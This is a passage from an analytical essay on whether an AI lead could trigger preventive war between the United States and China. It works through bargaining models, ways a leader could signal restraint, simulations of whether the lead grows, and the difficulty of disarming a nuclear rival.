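The last row has the same total decline as the first, spread over nine years. Fighting is never the better option for the follower, because the leader can always use the current year's benefits to compensate it for the next year's loss. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers a chance of hegemony. If so, the commitment problem might never cause a war. The follower would still do poorly. In this example, it accepts 75% of the benefits in the first year and 70% in the second, and by the seventh year it gets nothing.

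A much smaller sudden fall than the one in the example can make the follower fight. In the model, a permanent drop from 50% to anything below about 42% within a year is enough. The shift therefore doesn't have to give the leader permanent dominance, as long as it is quick and the follower expects never to recover from it.

### Who names the terms, and what a war costs

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a more general test. The leader can credibly promise the follower only what is left after the leader takes as much as it could win by fighting. War is unavoidable only if the follower would get more by fighting than from this year's benefits plus the most the leader could credibly promise later. Powell shows that the same test covers preventive wars, wars in which striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over territory that is itself a source of strength, such as the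 Golan Heights. In all three cases, a large and rapid shift in power destroys the bargain.

The permanent fall in the example narrowly fails this test. Next year the leader could expect 7.5 from a war (95% of 10, minus 2), so it could credibly leave the follower up to 2.5. Peace could then be worth as much as 3.25 to the follower, slightly more than the 3 it would get from fighting. The follower would have to receive all of this year's benefits, then at least 22% of them in every later year to keep it from fighting now, but no more than 25% to keep the leader from fighting later.

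The figure of 1 for peace depends on Fearon's assumption that the rising state makes all the demands and keeps everything the two sides gain by not fighting. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps that gain. Fearon's assumption seems more realistic for a leader that can impose its will on vital matters. Dominance would probably also reduce the leader's losses from war. If those losses fell from 2 to less than about 1.7, the example would meet Powell's test too, and peace would fail whichever state set the terms.

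The harm a war would do to the follower matters at least as much. If that harm would exceed the value of four years of the contested benefits, the follower would do better to submit, even to a permanent leader that took everything. A war between nuclear powers could easily do more harm than that. Fighting can therefore be the worse choice even when the commitment problem is real.

### The leader's motive when dominance is temporary

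In the two-year case, peace depended on the leader holding back, and the leader might have good reason not to. In its last year of dominance, it can expect 7.5 if it attacks. If it waits, it takes all of this year's benefits, but from next year the follower will be strong again and will insist on terms worth at least 3 out of 10. Waiting therefore gives the leader at most 1 + 0.9 × 7 = 7.3, so it attacks.

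Raising the cost of war from 2 to 2.3 would be enough to reverse the decision. But 7.3 is the most the leader could hope for from peace. If the leader expected to return to an even split, peace would be worth only 5.5, and the leader would attack unless war cost it more than 4.

A follower that foresees this will fight now. If it expects an attack in the second year of its weakness, peace is worth about −0.2 to it, compared with 3 for fighting now. Temporary dominance can therefore give the follower a now-or-never motive to attack before the dominance begins, and the leader a similar motive before it ends. In this example the leader's motive is more robust, because it passes Powell's test whichever side proposes the terms. This fits RAND's finding that attacks to preserve a monopoly on AGI are more likely than attacks to prevent one.

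A permanently dominant leader has no last year of dominance and so faces no such deadline, but it might still tire of the expense of deterring rivals. Powell describes a second route to war that requires no shift in power, in which deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. At δ = 0.9, spending 0.25 a year on deterrence indefinitely has a present cost of 2.5, more than the war cost of 2. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that if the United States had to stay ready indefinitely to inflict greater loss on the Soviet Union, the expense might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. The United States kept paying for decades and did not attack, so this motive does not always lead to war.

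### Why the usual enforcement disappears

Governments keep many promises that no court could enforce, because the other side can retaliate later. Suppose a dominant leader could gain an extra 0.3 a year by breaking a trade agreement, and the follower, once it recovered, could withhold cooperation worth 0.1 a year to the leader from then on. Suppose also that the leader values each year 10% less than the year before. If dominance lasts two years, the leader gains about 0.57 by breaking the agreement and loses about 0.81, so it keeps the agreement. If dominance lasts three years, it gains about 0.81 and loses about 0.73, so it breaks the agreement. If dominance is permanent, the leader gains 3 and loses nothing, because the follower never recovers enough to retaliate.

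Fearon makes a similar point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, but they don't help here because the one who gets shot dies and cannot retaliate. Fearon uses the story to explain wars in which striking first brings a large advantage, but it also applies to a follower that survives but can never hit back.

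Other countries usually help punish a state that breaks treaties, by trading less with it or refusing to ally with it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's paper to superintelligence, treats this as the main deterrent against a breach. A decisive strategic advantage removes that deterrent by definition, since the rest of the world could no longer constrain the leader, even over treaties signed beforehand. The post gives a personal estimate of more than 50% for the chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. It adds that other countries could tolerate a rival's superintelligence if the leader could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone, which they would find far more attractive than risking a nuclear war.

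Nuclear weapons may still make some promises enforceable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence, partly because an attacker could never test a disarming first strike in the real world. If he is right, a nuclear-armed follower would need little trust in a leader's promise not to invade, but its weapons would do much less to protect promises about trade or technology.

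### How a leader might make restraint believable

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* is the fullest attempt to work out how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to end their independence. One obstacle is the type-shift problem, which is that a government's intentions can change. Patell and Guest also identify a power-shift problem: penalties that would restrain a state today may be trivial to it once it is far more powerful than every other state.

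They examine four kinds of costly signal, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek. The kinds differ in when the leader pays and whether its later behaviour affects the bill:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | Anger among voters and allies | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain |
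| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI obey rules of restraint | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |

Sunk and instalment costs fail for the same reason. An aggressive leader has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it also expects to enjoy dominance afterwards. It will therefore spend whatever a restrained leader would spend, so the follower learns nothing from the spending. Once the advantage arrives, the money is gone whatever the leader does next, so it doesn't affect what the leader wants to do.

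The other two kinds can work, but the penalty or deposit would have to be very large. In the worked example, a permanent leader that had promised an even split would gain half the benefits every year by breaking its word. That gain is worth five years of everything the two sides were contesting, so the penalty or deposit would have to be worth at least as much. Patell and Guest think that a leader would still suffer some loss of reputation, since ruling as a tyrant has drawbacks compared with being admired for its prosperity, but that this is probably not enough on its own to make it keep its promise.

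A more ambitious promise is a foreclosure guarantee, in which the leader would make it impossible for itself to exploit its advantage, for instance by building AI that couldn't design devastating weapons, or that refused to even when its operators asked. Such a guarantee would completely reassure a follower that believed it. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model can often train the refusals away cheaply. The follower would also have to verify that the leader had no secret systems, which might mean inspecting data centres throughout its territory. Even AI that reliably refused to design weapons could contribute to ordinary research that others then turned into weapons.

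### Measures available now

Patell and Guest also propose a package of near-term measures. Diplomacy is the easiest of these. Promises prove little because anyone can make them, but regular contact gives rivals some evidence of what American officials want and could reveal a change of mind before it was too late. Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Devices built into AI chips might eventually prevent the training of especially threatening systems, though the technology may take several years to develop.

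The rest of the package concerns American institutions. The government could appoint officials with a record of caution about using force, and restrict who may use AI systems without the usual safeguards. It could let more members of Congress see secret weapons programmes derived from AI, and tighten the exceptions that allow a president to hide covert action from most of them. Congress could also insist on being consulted before a first strike. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but similar wording might not cover an attack with AI-derived weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours.

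Some of these steps could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons might lead a rival to think such weapons were close, and so encourage the attack the rules were meant to prevent. Patell and Guest acknowledge that none of the measures would be enough alone. They hope several together would be, because real adversaries are uncertain about so much.

The worked example shows how uncertainty about whether the leader will become dominant can prevent war. If the leader keeps a promise to share evenly, peace is worth 5 to the follower. If the leader breaks it next year and takes everything, peace is worth 0.5. War is worth 3, so the follower should hold off as long as it thinks the chance of betrayal is below about 44%. If the follower is sure the leader will become dominant and sees a 60% chance that the leader will abuse that dominance, it should fight. But if it also thinks the leader has only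 a 60% chance of becoming dominant, the chance of betrayal falls to 36%, and it should wait, even though the leader's promise is no more believable than before.

A follower also needs less reassurance about a temporary lead than about permanent dominance, because the promise has to hold for only a few years. If the dominance in the example is permanent, the follower could tolerate about a 7% chance of betrayal each year. A more patient follower, with a discount factor of 0.97 and the same losses from war, could tolerate only about 0.4% a year, or roughly one betrayal in 240 years. No constitution offers much evidence of such reliability. Patience therefore gives a follower more reason to doubt a lasting promise, even though it also makes the promise more valuable.

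### Which measures would survive permanent dominance

If a follower were certain that permanent dominance was coming, most of the near-term package would lose its force. Anger abroad would no longer matter much to the leader. Domestic restraints would last longer, because dominating other countries does not abolish the leading country's own courts, legislature or voters. But voters would have no obvious reason to punish a government for enriching them at foreigners' expense, and a later legislature could repeal whatever an earlier one had passed.

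Patell and Guest describe three more speculative mechanisms for such a case. They stress that the United States would be very far from considering any of the three today, and that it is far from obvious that the country should agree to them.

With an escrow, a third party would hold American assets and keep them if the United States broke its promise. If the assets came back on a fixed date, an aggressive leader could wait until then to act. That delay might be enough if the lead were temporary, since the follower could use the time to catch up, but it wouldn't protect a follower that can never catch up. Patell and Guest's better version would keep a large stock of AI chips abroad indefinitely while letting the United States use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a betrayal. However, a permanently dominant leader could build more chips at home until the ones abroad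 no longer mattered, or try to recover them by force. The deposit would have to grow with the leader's economy forever, and the leader would have to keep agreeing to increase it.

Active shields are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler. Simple limits, such as making a missile disable itself over a rival's territory, would be easier to check than a rule against striking first, which requires the weapon to detect who started a war. But shields reassure a follower only if they make up most of the leader's arsenal and the leader is not secretly building other weapons. A permanent leader would have unlimited time to build such weapons and could expel inspectors at any time.

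Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. It has a rough precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous, and the United States could still build replacements without the trigger.

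All three mechanisms restrain only the equipment that exists when the leader makes its promise, and permanent dominance would give the leader time to replace all of it. In principle, only a foreclosure guarantee that passed from one generation of AI to the next would avoid this, with each system refusing to help build a successor that lacked the guarantee. Nobody knows how to do this, and if it worked, developers might be unable to correct a mistake in the AI's goals. The same technique could also lock in far worse principles than respect for sovereignty.

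The remaining option is to change the shift in power itself. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength if this saves it from attack. Similarly, European powers once expected a state that gained land to let its rivals make compensating gains. The nearest equivalent in AI would be sharing chips or technology, and Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists technology-sharing agreements among the inducements that might persuade a rival not to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI progress, but admits that there is too little trust to rely on pledges alone. The proposal therefore relies mainly on resilience, including dispersed and protected AI infrastructure and the ability to retaliate after an attack.

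A follower that receives technology or keeps the means to retaliate has something it can still use if the leader's intentions change. But the leader has to allow this before becoming dominant, and has to give up enough that its dominance would no longer be permanent.

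## Whether an AI lead would widen or shrink

A follower that could expect to catch up on its own would not need such concessions. The third premise of the now-or-never argument, that nobody will reverse the leader's dominance, therefore depends partly on whether the lead would widen or shrink if both sides simply kept growing.

### A fixed lag under accelerating growth

Suppose the follower always produces what the leader produced one year earlier. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's then equals the leader's growth factor over the past year. If both economies grow by a steady 11% a year, the ratio stays at 1.11.

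The same one-year lag matters more if growth speeds up. Let the leader's output in year *t* be 1/(9 − t) and the follower's 1/(10 − t). The follower is still exactly one year behind, but each economy now grows faster as it gets larger:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 8.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 |

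The leader's formula gives an infinite output in year 9, so no real economy could follow this curve to its end, but one could follow something like it for a while. During that time, the follower's output would fall relative to the leader's, even though the follower was growing faster every year. To keep the ratio at 1.11, the follower would have to shorten its lag as growth sped up. By year 8.9, it could be only four days behind.

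Whether an AI lead widens therefore depends on how much growth accelerates, and on whether copying speeds up along with it.

### The argument that one country could outgrow the world

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 essay on national growth, argues that AGI could cause this kind of acceleration. A country can now use its output to build more machines, but not to create more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, more output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output. In Davidson's example, the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which at 3% growth puts it 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubled every two years and the leader stayed 14 years ahead, the leader would be seven doublings ahead and produce 128 times as much as the follower. It could gain this lead without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

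Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. Even if they are wrong, trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country got advanced AI at once and the United States stopped trading with them, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

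Davidson thinks that a lead in AI might take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 72%. China's would be two-thirds by the same calculation. The comparison is loose, since Britain started from a tiny share and took four centuries. But the United States and its allies already produce slightly more than half of world output, so as a bloc they would pass that point without any rise.

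No country makes everything it needs, so leaving world trade would reduce a leader's output. American chipmakers, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week in 11 days, so a leader might think the loss worth bearing. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get terms of trade that preserved its lead. All this assumes the break would hurt both sides about equally, but a leader that depended heavily on foreign machinery might lose much more than its rivals.

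Davidson is most persuaded by the objection that technology spreads. AI can do intellectual work, but it is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would therefore compete to sell their services abroad. Their systems might teach workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. People in the buyer's country would also learn something from each sale about how to make the product, and the seller has little reason to charge for that knowledge. American companies could all profit from sales that together end their country's lead. The government could ban the sales, but the companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

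Copying may be too slow to narrow the leader's lead. If technology advanced a hundred times as fast as today and engineers still took a year to dissect and reproduce a product, their copy would be out of date by the equivalent of a century of progress at today's pace. Leaks might also become rarer as AI took over research and fewer people knew the secrets. But the follower's engineers would have AI too, and there is no obvious reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since a copier has the finished product to study. The disagreement is about how good the follower's AI would be during the months when growth was fastest. A follower with nearly equal AI could shorten its lag as progress accelerated, while one with much weaker AI probably couldn't.

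A bloc might also hesitate to outgrow the others because of the precedent it would set. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson doubts that this worry would stop a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country whose government could keep its regions from breaking away.

Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports until authoritarian countries fall far behind. A small group that had seized power and used obedient AI to run the government might also attempt it. Rivals could probably see such an effort happening, because it would mean banning many profitable sales. But chip controls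 already exist, so China may reasonably wonder whether the effort has begun.

A single company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that would help its rivals, but it would start with far less machinery. Davidson imagines a company that has $1 trillion of machinery, against $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and nine months left of a monopoly on advanced AI. To catch up in that time, it would have to double its machinery every month. Davidson thinks this is unlikely right after AGI, when doubling might take about a year, but more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

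### What happens when the leader's growth slows

Growth can't accelerate forever. Suppose that in the example above, technology reaches its limits at an output of 10. The leader gets there in year 8.9 and stops growing, with eleven times the follower's output. The follower's growth keeps accelerating, so the ratio falls to 6 by year 9.4 and to 2 by year 9.8, and the two are equal in year 9.9. In total, the leader has more than twice the follower's output for less than two years.

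Acceleration alone produces a very large but short-lived lead. If the follower's lag stays fixed and both countries face the same limit, the follower reaches that limit one lag after the leader does. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to use it before then, for example to suppress its rivals by force.

Forethought's essay describes a more peaceful possibility, in which the leader takes resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. If a leader had 90% of world output when it became possible to collect the rest, and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, others could later match its technology and still have only a ninth of its resources. A proportionate share would be enough if the leader took it while its lead was near its peak and then kept it.

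### A model of two competing blocs

A lead might also widen without any explosion in growth, if the leader could keep reinvesting what it gained. Sytsma tests this with a model of two blocs that tracks three gaps between them: *x* in the quality of AI, *z* in how widely each economy uses it, and *h* in the hardware available to run it. The gaps are differences in logarithms, so 0 means that the blocs are equal, 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. In the equations below, a prime marks a gap's rate of change per year:

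x′ = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

z′ = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

h′ = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The leader's head start consists of φ, ξ and ψ, which last between 3 and 24 months and then fade. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower learns and invests. For instance, a λx of −0.14 halves the technology gap about every five years. Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion with a positive λx, which means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.

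The remaining letters describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely generates experience that improves it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). The income gap *y* helps pay for hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware holds back use (τ). If investors respond quickly and hardware is plentiful, *y* equals *x* + *z*.

With plentiful hardware, a lead dies out only if two conditions hold:

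λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The second condition requires the natural decay of the gaps to outweigh the loop in which wider use improves AI and better AI is used more widely. If both gaps decay at a rate of 0.2 a year, the left side is 0.04, and the lead grows when β and ρ both exceed 0.2, even without an intelligence explosion.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more hardware, use AI more widely and learn from that use. Sytsma calls this a hardware moat. If λx is negative, the lead grows when β·μ > λx(λh + μ). With a λx of −0.1, a λh of −0.2 and a μ of 0.05, β must exceed 0.3. At Sytsma's lowest value of μ, 0.003, which reflects worldwide cloud spending in 2025, β would have to exceed 6.5, but the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. The hardware moat would therefore require the leader to reinvest far more of its advantage than spending in 2025 suggested.

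### The simulations and their assumptions

Because nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. Results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts were:

| Head start | Investment responds | Lead dies out | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
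| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead disappears in about a fifth of the runs, regardless of the length of the head start. A longer head start mainly increases the size of the lead in runs where the lead grows. The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach a hundredfold gap in 20 years.

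Sytsma counts both of the last two columns as a decisive economic advantage, but their outcomes differ greatly. In the runs that stay below a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. That lead falls short of dominance, and the two decades would look like an ordinary rivalry.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 96% have self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). Another 80 reach it through the hardware moat, and only two through the loop between use and improvement alone. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to reach the gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing technology take only three years.

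These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The simulations draw λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive. Within the other ranges, any positive λx makes the lead grow, so the chosen ranges made at least that share of runs expected to diverge. Nearly four in five of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx reach a hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx, only about one in eighteen reaches that gap, and the lead dies out in more than half.

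The upper limit of 0.50 rests partly on a guess about copying, so the simulations build in an answer to much of what they might seem to test. Sytsma starts with software progress of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale and assumes that automated research would make it four times as fast, which adds three times 1.4. Sytsma counts half of this increase towards the quality of AI and assumes that a quarter of that survives as a lasting gap after rivals have learned what they can. Multiplying these gives about 0.5. If only a twentieth survived, the limit would be about 0.1, and the share of runs in which the lead dies out would roughly double, to 42%.

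This figure also doesn't fit the model's equation. The calculation gives a constant addition to the leader's growth rate, but the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap, so the addition grows as the gap widens. With λx at 0.5, this feedback alone would turn a 1% advantage in technology into a hundredfold one in about 12 years.

The conditions for a growing lead seem more useful than the percentages, because they show what a government would need to measure. But they describe only two blocs, with no allies and with fixed rates of learning and copying. Sytsma notes that if copying became stronger as the gap grew, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead level off at a large but finite size. The opening pages describe falling behind as "essentially permanent", but the model better supports the concluding chapter, where Sytsma says the outcome need not be permanent because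 conditions can change and rivals can respond.

### Acting after the gap becomes visible

Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction of data centres. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

Where technology isn't self-reinforcing, strong denial prevents a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of cases and medium denial in 67.5%. Where it is self-reinforcing, even strong denial prevents the gap in only 11.5% of cases and delays it by little more than a year in the rest. Strong containment prevents the gap in 19.3% of cases without self-reinforcing technology and 0.8% of cases with it. Acting before the gap reaches fivefold helps, but early denial still prevents a hundredfold gap in only about a quarter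 of the cases with self-reinforcing technology.

This only partly supports the now-or-never argument. If AI progress speeds up further AI progress, a follower that waits until the gap is visible has lost most of its chance of catching up. But that chance was poor to begin with, at least for policies of this kind, so acting early might not work even if it is necessary.

Again, the result partly reflects the design. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, while the positive draws reach 0.5, so denial removes the self-reinforcement only where it was already weak. A more drastic measure might do better. The encouraging figure of 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs. It also assumes that a country with a fifth of its rival's income could still control supplies the rival needed, which might be true of a country that made an irreplaceable machine, but probably not of most followers.

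### How followers catch up

A follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's research. It can read published methods, download openly released models, hire people who know how the leader's systems work, or steal what it can't get legally. If the leader sells access to a model, the follower can also train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Even an announcement can help. When OpenAI introduced o1, one of its first reasoning models, in 2024, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model spent longer on a problem. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

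The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a few months later, after copying and improving on American training techniques. R1 appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. Sytsma takes this as evidence that rivals could close the gap in capabilities at the time, which leaves open whether they still can later.

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance also falls as methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of how quickly this happens, which imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could therefore match the leader's current model in about 20 to 27 months without buying more chips, provided it learned of every improvement. The leader would have better models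 by then, but the follower may care more about reaching a particular threshold, such as being able to protect its nuclear command systems, than about catching up.

Much of the knowledge a follower needs has been public. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the openly available methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. A follower could have used all of these improvements. However, the experiment covered only small models and fairly easy tests. If data does matter more than design, a leader that learns from its customers may also have an advantage that followers can't get from published papers, much like the β in Sytsma's model.

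AI companies have already overtaken one another. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, and OpenAI took the lead. By this account, the same kind of advance sped up Anthropic's progress by a similar amount in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. Both companies are American, though, and knowledge probably moves more easily between them than between the United States and China.

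A leader can make copying harder by keeping its best systems to itself. Rivals can't distil a model they have no access to, and they may not know how good it is. The leader's advantage could then grow even while the gap between publicly available models looked stable.

Having equally good models would not make two countries equally powerful. Sytsma points out that a follower may close the gap in capabilities while remaining behind in data centres and in its use of AI across the economy. A leader could also build the best models but be slow to use them. China has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale, which might give it an advantage even without the best models.

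### The American lead over China in late 2026

In late 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese and some months behind. How much this lag matters depends on how fast the leading models are improving.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared straight-line trends with accelerating curves, including the hyperbolic kind used in the example above, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Reasoning models accounted for most of the acceleration.

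More recent evidence comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI published a record of how well 13 of its models predicted unseen material from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, a rival six months behind would have to cut its lag to less than four weeks to keep the same gap in log-perplexity.

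OpenAI's sudden improvement may not continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the improvement came from applying two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, it was a single jump, which a follower might later make too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but doubts it. OpenAI admits that the test used only a small amount of data.

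Pretraining also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The record also covers only one American company, so it can't show whether Chinese developers have sped up as well. It shows that a given lag may have become a greater disadvantage, but not that China's lag has grown.

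The most important unknown is whether AI research has begun to reinforce itself, as a positive λx would require. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) considers evidence that AI has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running short of computing power for experiments. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely than before, but far from inevitable, because a shortage could still appear. If China had its own explosion a few months after the United States, the gap would first widen and then close, unless the United States had used the interval to make its lead permanent.

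A follower's prospects also depend on whether progress comes from ideas or from chips, since ideas are easier to copy. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. This suggests that a country with fewer chips could stay close if it learned the methods. But Kaplan also thinks that computing power may still be the most important resource for AI research, so a country short of chips might find it harder to discover new methods on its own.

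By a rough calculation, a country that could get no new chips might fall a further six or seven months behind each year if its rival still got them. This assumes that the two start level and share all improvements in methods, which together halve the computing power needed every six to eight months. It also assumes that the rival increases the computing power it uses for training fivefold each year, as Epoch AI (2026) estimates developers of leading language models have done since 2020. Kaplan's account suggests that the true figure could be lower, because computing power has recently contributed less than methods have.

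Chinese companies had been using advanced chips in overseas data centres without importing them. An American rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The rule is too recent to have had a measurable effect on the gap, and Chinese companies may obtain licences or find other chips. But if the rule works as intended while American progress keeps accelerating, China's lag will lengthen and each month of it will be a greater disadvantage.

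## Whether a leader could hold rivals down and keep itself intact

A leader could widen its lead for decades without achieving permanent dominance. It would also have to keep its rivals from resisting or rebuilding, and keep its own political order intact, since a rival that can't catch up may still outlast a leader that collapses. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to holding rivals down. The threats to a leader's own order include those that have troubled every government so far, such as ageing rulers, disloyal officials and unforeseen changes.

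### What disarming a nuclear rival would take

A state has a second-strike capability if it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this kind of deterrence was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union from total war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could try to overcome a rival's second-strike capability in three ways. It could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike, cut the communications through which the rival's leaders would order retaliation, or intercept the missiles the rival fired back.

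Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one would gain very little. Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud. An attacker would have to find all of these trucks within minutes or hours, while also striking the submarines and silos.

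Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. The American command system has more than 150 components, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has ceased to exist. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a response even if its leaders were dead.

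Missile defences have to intercept warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within about half an hour of launch, and distinguish them from decoys that cost less than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

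The attacker would have to succeed at nearly everything. Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher before it fires. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. A missile defence that stopped 90% of the remaining missiles would raise the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed to about 90%. But if a submarine with 200 warheads also survived, about 20 would get through the same defence. These figures assume that each failure is independent, but in a real attack, one mistake about what a decoy looks like could leave dozens of launchers intact.

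### How an AI lead might make it possible

*The Manhattan Trap* quotes Aschenbrenner's prediction that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) attributes to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang the similar view that superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike, and treats that view as an example of the hype about military AI.

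Katzke and Futerman accept the prediction only for the sake of argument. For it to hold, they say, superintelligence would have to both undermine nuclear retaliation and improve military power extremely quickly or in a single leap. If the improvement were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, or see what was coming and interfere. Speed also affects whether retaliation fails, because an attacker has to improve faster than its rival can adapt.

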